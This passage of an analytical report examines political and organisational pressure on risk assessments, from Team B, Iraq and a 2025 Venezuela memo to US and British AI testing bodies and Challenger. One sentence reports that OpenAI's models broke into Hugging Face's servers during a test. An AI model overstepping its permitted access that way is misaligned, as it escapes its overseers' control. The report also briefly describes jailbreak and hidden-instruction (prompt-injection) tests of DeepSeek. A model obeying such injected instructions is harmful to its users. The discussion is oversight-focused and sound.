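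The senators who investigated also disagreed. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) criticised the narrow range of opinion on the panel and included separate views from committee members. Gary Hart thought the exercise disguised a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that Team B's view of Soviet aims had since become respectable. It had, but that is not evidence that the view was correct.

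The error predates the panel, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the panel caused it. A 1989 CIA review found that official estimates had overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation every year from 1974, two years before Team B met. The panel may still have made the error worse.

Nobody seems to have pressured the panellists, who wrote what they believed, so their report was not distorted under the definition used here. But the organisers had already determined its conclusion by choosing who would be on the panel.

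### Iraq's weapons, 2002

The most debated case is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, at the request of senators who were about to vote on war, and concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

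The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented because it thought the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's experts on uranium centrifuges, disputed a main part of the case. It thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges. But it still endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

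The best direct evidence of self-censorship in the affair concerns the Energy Department's odd position. Slate highlighted two remarks that department analysts made to the Silberman-Robb commission, which President Bush had appointed to find out what went wrong. One analyst said the department's position "made sense politically but not substantively". Another said the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding.

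The official inquiries nonetheless found no evidence that political pressure changed analysts' conclusions. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials tried to coerce analysts into changing their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission reported in 2005 that the analysts who assessed those weapons all denied skewing anything under political pressure, but it added that their work environment did not encourage scepticism.

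These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest largely on asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure. Few people would say yes, and Curlee points out that those who give in can tell themselves they were merely persuaded. The CIA's ombudsman, who heard complaints of politicisation, told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in his 32-year career.

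The political scientist Robert Jervis made the best case that pressure was not the main cause of the error about Iraq's weapons. Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons programmes before, obstructed inspectors for years, and put up with ruinous sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by showing that he had nothing. Almost anyone would have concluded that he was hiding something. The intelligence services of France, Germany and Russia, whose governments opposed the war, also believed he probably had some weapons, and pressure from the American vice president can't explain why they did.

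Jervis also tested the politicisation explanation against the estimates on Iraq and terrorism. The administration pushed hardest for evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaida, and the CIA's head of analysis, Jami Miscik, threatened to resign over it. In an exchange quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, Jervis wrote that if politicisation explained the estimates, they would have converged on what the administration preferred, but "on Iraq and terrorism, they never did."

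This is a good argument, but it shows less than Jervis wanted. Pressure works best where the evidence is ambiguous, which is the point of Pillar's sliding lever. The CIA had fairly firm grounds for doubting the al-Qaida link. On weapons, it had Iraq's suspicious history and a few unreliable sources, so slight pressure could change its judgement a lot. Analysts who had just refused the White House on one subject may also have been reluctant to do so on another.

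The agreement among foreign intelligence services is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several relied on the same sources. The most damaging source was an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who made up claims about mobile germ-warfare laboratories. German intelligence interviewed him and passed on his claims. Similarly, if five AI companies ran the same flawed test and all found their models safe, their results would count as a single piece of evidence.

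Rovner (2012) argues that pressure from policymakers before the war led the agencies to transform worst-case scenarios. Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, also thinks that the wish for war shaped the analysis. Their case is strongest on the estimate's language. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared the estimate with earlier American assessments and judged that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The evidence from the tubes and Curveball was fairly new, so some of the shift may have been an honest response to bad evidence.

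I think shared assumptions are enough to explain why analysts believed that Iraq had weapons, but they don't explain as well why the analysts were so sure.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited many of the suspected sites without finding the weapons. That should have lowered the agencies' confidence, but they never revised the estimate. By then the administration had publicly committed itself, and a revision would have been very unwelcome.

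### The Venezuela assessment, 2025

Historians had to wait years for the Vietnam cables. In the latest American dispute the emails leaked within two months.

In late January 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the intelligence agencies, whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. The answer mattered legally because the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president deport citizens of a country that is invading the United States, and gang members acting on their government's orders might count as invaders. Curlee, then a White House official, relayed the request, so she writes about the affair as a participant as well as a critic.

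CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* describes what followed. The council answered in February that the government was not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act anyway on 15 March, and five days later the New York Times reported the council's finding. On 24 March Joe Kent told the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, to "rethink" it. Kent was acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. On 3 April he wrote that the text needed some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

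CSIS gives a fair account of the innocent explanation. Officials often ask analysts to revisit an old judgement, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had been interviewing detained migrants, some of whom blamed the Venezuelan government. But such a request is innocent only if it leaves the answer open, and Kent's April email gave a political reason for changing the text.

The council hardly changed its answer in its memo of 7 April, which concluded that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts agreed with the main assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate. The other agencies had seen the interviews behind this view and discounted them, because detained migrants had reasons to say what their captors wanted to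 hear.

Gabbard's office released a redacted copy on 5 May in response to a freedom-of-information request. Eight days later she removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

Gabbard's office has given several reasons for the firings. It said the two officials opposed the president, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins was "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. In August, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* said Gabbard had removed former leaders of the council for leaking classified information. These reasons could all be true, but none disputes the memo's evidence. The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro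 Partnership With Tren De Aragua* did dispute the memo's substance, arguing that the analysts had played down the government's ties to the gang.

The accusation against Collins has to meet the same standard as the one against Kent. Even if Collins disliked Trump's policy, an accuser would still need to show that this dislike changed the finding. That is difficult to show when the other agencies agreed with the finding and the FBI's dissent accepted its main point.

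Kent's emails are good evidence that leaders wanted a different conclusion and that the analysts knew it. But the estimate barely changed, so the charge that pressure distorted this memo fails. As in Georgiou's case, any distortion would come later, in the work of colleagues who saw what happened to Collins.

Curlee thinks it has already come. She writes that the administration also fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over bomb-damage assessments that contradicted the president. She links such dismissals to the White House's apparent surprise in 2026 when Iran, at war with the United States, closed the Strait of Hormuz. Her later article, *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026), complicates this argument by noting that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned the president that Iran would do this. If so, people did speak up, and the failure was that the president ignored them.

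Gabbard's office had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 when she left in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and her acting successor, Bill Pulte, made further cuts. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who took over in August, has since scrapped several of Gabbard's and Pulte's projects. By November the office had fewer than 1,000 people, and Clayton was asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report cited in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). So far he has mainly asked staff whom the office had borrowed from other agencies.

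### Dissents, standards and ombudsmen

American agencies record disagreements inside their joint estimates, so a minority can put its view on paper. In 2002 this preserved the better answer on Iraq's nuclear programme, but it didn't change the main judgement or stop the war. One reason is that the administration gave the public a short version of the estimate that left out many of the caveats and did not identify the dissenting agencies. Senator Bob Graham, who read the classified text, later wrote that the difference between the two versions made him question the White House's honesty. He voted against the war, though he already had doubts about it.

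A dissent is therefore most useful when it appears alongside the conclusion. If an AI company's staff disagree about whether a model is safe to release, stating the disagreement in the published summary might help to prevent an accident, whereas a note in an internal file will help investigators afterwards.

The agencies also have written standards for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which require analysts to be objective and protect their right to record alternative views. The Venezuela memo looks like careful work. It spends half a page explaining how the analysts weighed the law-enforcement sources, and it lists the developments that would change their minds. This let outsiders see why most agencies had rejected the migrants' testimony. The directive may not have caused this care, since good analysts might have done the same without it.

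The directive binds analysts more than it binds their bosses, who can use it against them. According to Curlee, the CIA's director retracted 19 finished reports for allegedly failing to meet standards of objectivity. Gabbard closed the council's long-range forecasting group after her staff found that its draft report broke the standards. Her office reported this finding in a fact sheet and complained in the same sentence that the draft served an agenda "counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Being inconvenient for the president doesn't make a forecast careless or biased. Curlee wants Congress to require a written explanation for any retraction. AI companies that withdraw or rewrite a risk report could publish such an explanation without waiting for a law.

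Ombudsmen have mostly been good at describing pressure after it has happened. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reports that in 2021 the intelligence ombudsman found that CIA officials had played down China's interference in the 2020 election because they opposed the president's policies. The case is useful because the slant came from the analysts themselves, and an insider was willing to find against them. But the finding came after the election. The ombudsman also works within the office of the director of national intelligence, which makes it awkward to complain there about the director, and having an ombudsman did not keep Collins in his job.

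### Why the choice of a competing team matters

A competing team can find mistakes that people who share an office no longer notice, but its verdict is weaker evidence if the team was unlikely to reach a different one.

Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign threat is large. He asks a team with no fixed view, which would call the threat large 80% of the time if it really were large and 30% of the time if it were not. The team reports that the threat is large. His estimate should rise to

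0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 73%.

Now suppose he picks people who already believe the threat is large, and who would say so 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it weren't. The same calculation gives about 51%. He has learned almost nothing from their verdict, though he may think he has learned a lot if he forgets how he chose them.

Such a team can still be useful, because other people can check its arguments. Team B's complaint about studying weapons in isolation was worth hearing whoever made it. But readers should treat such a team's report as advocacy, and somebody should appoint another team to argue the other side. In 1976, nobody appointed a panel of people who thought the CIA overestimated the Soviet threat.

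The same arithmetic applies to second opinions on AI. A company learns little when reviewers approve its model if it hired them knowing they find fears about AI overblown. The same is true of a campaign group whose reviewers condemn the model after building a reputation for predicting catastrophe. It would be better to choose reviewers for their skill, before anyone knows what they think of the model, and to give them the same evidence the original team had.

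## Government testing of AI models

An AI company that lets a government test its model can get a second opinion from reviewers it didn't choose. Government testers don't depend on the company's fees, and some can see classified information about what attackers can do. But politicians set the testers' budgets and can replace their leaders, as President Trump did at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those politicians may want mild findings about their own country's companies and alarming ones about a rival country's companies or a model they have just restricted.

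### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American testing centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up without an act of Congress, so the next administration could change its job without one. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its 2026 name, CAISSI, includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

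The centre's job changed along with its name. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed spreading AI through the American economy and helping American AI win users abroad among the centre's focus areas. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An office that promotes a product has a reason to test it leniently. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

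The centre cannot make a company hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. The centre therefore needs goodwill from the companies to get a model and from Lutnick to decide what to do with it.

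The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took over as acting director. An acting director who also runs the parent agency has little time to defend the centre in an argument with the White House, though these departures don't show that anyone interfered with a test.

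### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director. The centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was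 already doing, so the pause may have stemmed partly from a dispute over who should do that work, as well as from secrecy.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the same Journal article in a footnote, so it doesn't independently confirm the instruction. Stronger evidence came in August, when members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November, when the Associated Press said, in the story ABC News carried, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

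That description is a little too broad, because the centre has published at least one result since the reported halt. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The centre also still publishes advice on how to test models, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

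The White House was meanwhile becoming more involved with the centre's staff. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the three senior officials due to move there would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre, which puts the invitation around April, before the halt. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

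Later that month Jay Clayton was chosen to run the cyber office until the Senate voted on a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Clayton already led the intelligence agencies and coordinated the government's AI policy. If the October plan still holds, the testers will answer partly to the man responsible for making that policy succeed.

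### The unpublished testing framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful new models before releasing them. Companies and officials would choose "trusted partners" who would also get early access. In early August the White House said the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal its contents. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

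The order makes only the measurement of cyber abilities secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. The framework was expected to cover ordinary contract terms, such as confidentiality and the protection of companies' intellectual property, which nobody could use to build a weapon.

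The companies, unlike the public, had a chance to shape the rules. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration sent some of them a draft, which they returned with edits. Officials then presented the final version at a meeting where nobody could photograph or scan it, so the companies must now work partly from memory. The final version contained no process for companies to report publicly on accidents their models cause before release. There is no evidence that the companies asked to leave this out, but outsiders can't check without the draft and the companies' edits.

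Secrecy may also weaken the tests by discouraging companies from joining the framework, which is voluntary. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that firms left out of the briefing would not join because they knew too little about the framework. At the briefing, officials said they planned a public event to promote it.

On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified tests. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has never seen. It contrasts the government with OpenAI on disclosure. OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging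 Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and OpenAI and two outside evaluators published long accounts of the break-in within about six weeks.

The agencies reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but the cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So far, the request for records on AI testing has led to a lawsuit and a letter of refusal, whereas a 2025 request under the same law secured the release of the Venezuela memo within weeks of its completion.

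### How well each claim is supported

The events of 2026 are easy to run together into a story of political control, but the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The centre has had no permanent director since July | Public record |
| Officials told it in June to pause its public reports on models | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, supported by the later lack of reports |
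| The White House planned to take in three of its senior officials | One unnamed White House official, quoted by The Information |
| Its officials report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, quoted by the Associated Press |
| The White House is withholding the testing framework | Its officials' statements and a letter in the lawsuit |
| Somebody changed the result of a test | No public evidence |

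The unnamed sources may be right, and their accounts are consistent with one another. But the sources are inside the government, and some of them may have lost an argument over who should control the testing.

The last row matters most. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians or their staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. In this report's terms, there is good evidence of pressure but none that it altered a finding. There is more evidence of muting, since people outside the government no longer see most of what the centre learns about American models. The halt also makes any future alteration harder to detect, because a leaked draft is most useful when there is a published version to compare it with.

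### The case for secrecy and for closeness to the president

The administration has a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. The Journal linked the halt to worries that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A report explaining exactly how testers got a model to break into a network would help criminals do the same. The test questions also need to stay secret so that companies can't train their models on them.

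But this argument is a stronger reason to withhold the details of a test than to withhold its conclusion. The centre could state that a model gave substantial help with a cyberattack, describe the kind of test in general terms and keep the attack itself in a classified annex. Even that summary might sometimes be dangerous, for instance if it drew attackers to a model already on sale. Delaying publication until the company had fixed the problem would deal with most such cases without a general halt.

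Supporters of the move to the White House say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. That is very little for an office that must keep up with some of the richest companies in the world, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase its funding. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people deciding AI policy.

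They have a point, since an accurate test does no good if nobody with power reads it. The State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear programme but had little effect on the decision to go to war. Still, the president's advisers can read test results early and help choose which dangers to test for without having any say over the results or their publication. A written rule giving CAISI's director the final say over both the results and their publication would let the centre have influence and stay independent. CAISI doesn't appear to have such a rule, and with no permanent director, it isn't clear who would invoke it.

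### Evaluations of Chinese models

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the change of administration, the American centre has mostly published full evaluations of Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the administration told the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

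The first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were given. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

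There is little reason to doubt the measurements. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat similar tests, so faking a result would have been a foolish risk. The gap on malicious requests is also too large for a slightly unfair choice of questions to explain, and knowing about it was useful to a business deciding whether to use DeepSeek.

Accurate test results can still mislead the public if politicians choose which ones to publish. Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will learn about the four flawed Chinese models but not the four flawed American ones.

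The choice of which models to compare also affects the result. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60 on some test, the best American model scores 80 but costs ten times as much, and an American model at the Chinese price scores 55. A tester could truthfully report that the Chinese model is 20 points behind or 5 points ahead. The centre did consider price in its DeepSeek evaluation, and found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

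The propaganda part of that evaluation is weaker. The centre measured how often each model repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government, and DeepSeek's models did so far more often than the American ones. This finding is useful, but the centre did not test for claims favoured by the American government, on which the models might have ranked differently. The results therefore don't show which models are politically neutral.

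The centre has published some unfavourable findings about American products. In 2025 it described flaws it had found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, after the company had fixed them. Chinese models may deserve more public testing, because American businesses use them and their makers have no agreements with the centre. But these reasons for testing Chinese models don't explain why the results for American ones should stay private.

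Senator Ted Budd's letter shows how publication can depend on whom the findings embarrass. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praises the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". He also argues that open findings help every researcher. But a senator will find it easier to defend a testing office when its reports are bad news for Beijing than when they hurt employers in his own state.

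The best remedy would be to decide in advance which models to cover. The centre could promise to publish results from the same tests, in the same format, for every model above a certain level of ability, wherever its maker is based. People would then notice if a result was missing and ask why.

### When the tester's department can also ban the model

The Commerce Department contains both the testing centre and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. On 12 June 2026, three days after the Journal reported the halt, the bureau restricted exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government cited national security, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Protect Democracy said the order gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and relied on a power that no government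 had used against an AI model before. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer, including those in the United States.

Other accounts of the government's reasons differ. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Journal's Amrith Ramkumar said officials had in effect told Anthropic its models weren't safe for the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* carried a report that tied the order to suspicions that someone in China had access to them. Testing the models could help settle whether they were too dangerous for the public, but not who had access. The bureau first let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted all the controls. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a real danger or the government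 had exaggerated one.

Protect Democracy's account of the order mentions no finding by the testing centre, so the centre may have had nothing to do with it. The arrangement still gives both companies and testers a reason to be less frank. A company may give the testers less access, or choose not to take part, if it knows its results could reach officials with the power to shut down its best product. The testers would embarrass the secretary they work for if they found that a model he had banned was harmless, or that it was dangerous after he had lifted the ban.

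The government's history with Anthropic makes this problem worse. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That doesn't prove the export order was a punishment, and the order lasted only two and a half weeks, which would be short for a punishment. But because of the earlier dispute, many people would distrust an unexplained finding against Anthropic, even if it was correct.

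Combining the two powers is sometimes reasonable. The US Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence on new medicines and can keep them off the market, and few people want to split it up. But the law requires drug companies to submit their data, the agency publishes most of its reasons for approving a drug, and a company can challenge a refusal. The Commerce Department depends on AI companies to volunteer their models, and it used its power over Anthropic without publishing its evidence. Either making testing compulsory or publishing the department's reasons would reduce the conflict without requiring a new agency.

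### The British institute

Britain's testers also work inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the day of the renaming, the ministry announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to use AI in public services.

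The British testers' formal position isn't much stronger than the Americans'. No law protects their independence, a minister can change what they work on, and they too rely on companies to provide models voluntarily. But their budget is about eight times as large, which lets them do more of the work themselves, and they don't share a department with officials who have banned a model. They have also published more about the abilities of leading models, including American ones.

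That record is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the fact that Britain has few leading AI companies, so an alarming result seldom hurts a British firm. The institute would probably face more pressure if it found a serious danger in a model that British ministries depended on, or in one whose maker was about to build a large data centre in Britain. People outside the government might not find out if this happened.

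### Author control in the International AI Safety Report

Governments can also pay for an assessment and agree in advance not to control it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and the dangers it poses. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About thirty countries and several international bodies nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent writers have full discretion over the content.

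At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, scientists write the long reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary afterwards, but it also lets delegates negotiate the wording that most readers will see. The AI report's writers can publish a sentence that a government dislikes, though the government can then ignore it more easily. The AI report's approach seems better suited to its subject, because nearly all the leading companies are in a few countries, and a veto would give the most power to the governments with the most at stake.

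Britain still provides the report's secretariat and chose its chair, so the writers depend on a government for money and staff. They also have to rely mainly on published research. If the American centre does not publish its results on American models, Bengio's writers will still be free to write what they like about those models, but with less evidence.

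## Deadlines and optimism inside an organisation: Challenger and the 737 MAX

Pressure can also come from within an organisation. When an organisation has promised its customers a delivery date, or its funders a number of launches, its staff have a reason to decide that the product is ready. Outsiders rarely see this happen, but two accident inquiries obtained the internal papers and questioned the people involved. One followed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the other followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

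### Two estimates of the shuttle's risk

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

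If the risk on each flight is p, the chance of at least one loss in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Challenger was on the 25th shuttle flight, so the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 implies a 0.025% chance of a loss by then, and the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 implies 22%. NASA flew 135 missions in total and lost two shuttles. Two or more losses in that many flights would occur 39% of the time at the engineers' figure, but about once in a million times at the managers'.

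Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the shuttle's risk for NASA, and found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon afterwards. They also removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents, and concluded that a detailed analysis in January 1986 would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of its true level.

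| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| What a detailed analysis could have found in 1986 | about 1 in 50 | 40% |
| NASA's recalculation with hindsight | about 1 in 10 | 93% |

These reconstructions depend on a model built with hindsight, but they suggest that ignorance explains only a fivefold error. The managers' figure was too low by a further factor of about 2,000.

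Feynman offered two explanations. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly talked to their engineers. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* gives some support to the first. NASA had to analyse the shuttle's risk because it planned to launch a probe carrying plutonium. The first study found that boosters of this type had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume a failure probability of 1 in 1,000", or even less. The Air Force complained that the study had disregarded the data it had gathered, apparently at the sponsor's direction. During the Apollo programme, a study had given a Moon landing less than a 5% chance of success, and NASA's administrator had then stopped such analysis because he feared the numbers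 "could do irreparable harm".

Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, NASA engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman also found that NASA had relaxed its safety criteria to keep flights on schedule. NASA originally followed an aviation rule that let a part fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing, and counted a crack as a failure. When cracks appeared in the engines' turbine blades, NASA stopped halving the time and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks. Officials then argued that only a complete fracture was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Challenger's last flight would have brought one engine very close to the limit.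 AI companies that shorten their testing to meet a release date could defend the decision with similar arguments, each of which might sound reasonable.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the next few hours from testimony.

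At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol raised its concerns with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project. Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a launch delay and suggested telling the head of the shuttle programme. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed study, and decided against it.

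A longer call began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber would be harder and might seal the joint too slowly. When somebody asked him to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do that. Somebody else pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which was a fair objection to blaming the cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

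George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He later acknowledged that he might have said the rule could delay the launch until April.

At about 10:30 Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said the group had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without polling the engineers to recommend a launch.

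Thiokol gave NASA its new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Soon afterwards he and Mulloy telephoned the head of the shuttle programme about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but didn't mention the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't.

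When the evidence is this ambiguous, whoever carries the burden of proof will lose. Suppose the engineers had known that the joint had a 30% chance of failing. Neither they nor NASA could have proved whether it would hold. The shuttle would have flown under a rule of "launch unless someone proves it unsafe" and stayed on the ground under a rule of "launch only if someone proves it safe". An AI company faces the same choice of rules when its tests of a new model are inconclusive.

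Thiokol's two recommendations can be compared like a draft and its published version, and almost no new evidence arrived between them. One argument got more attention during the break. Mason said the managers discussed tests in which O-rings sealed even with large pieces cut out. He denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. But Lund attributed his reversal to a change in what he had to prove, and the commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

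### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose Challenger as a case study in organisational misconduct. Like many readers of the commission's report, she initially believed that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how archival research changed her mind.

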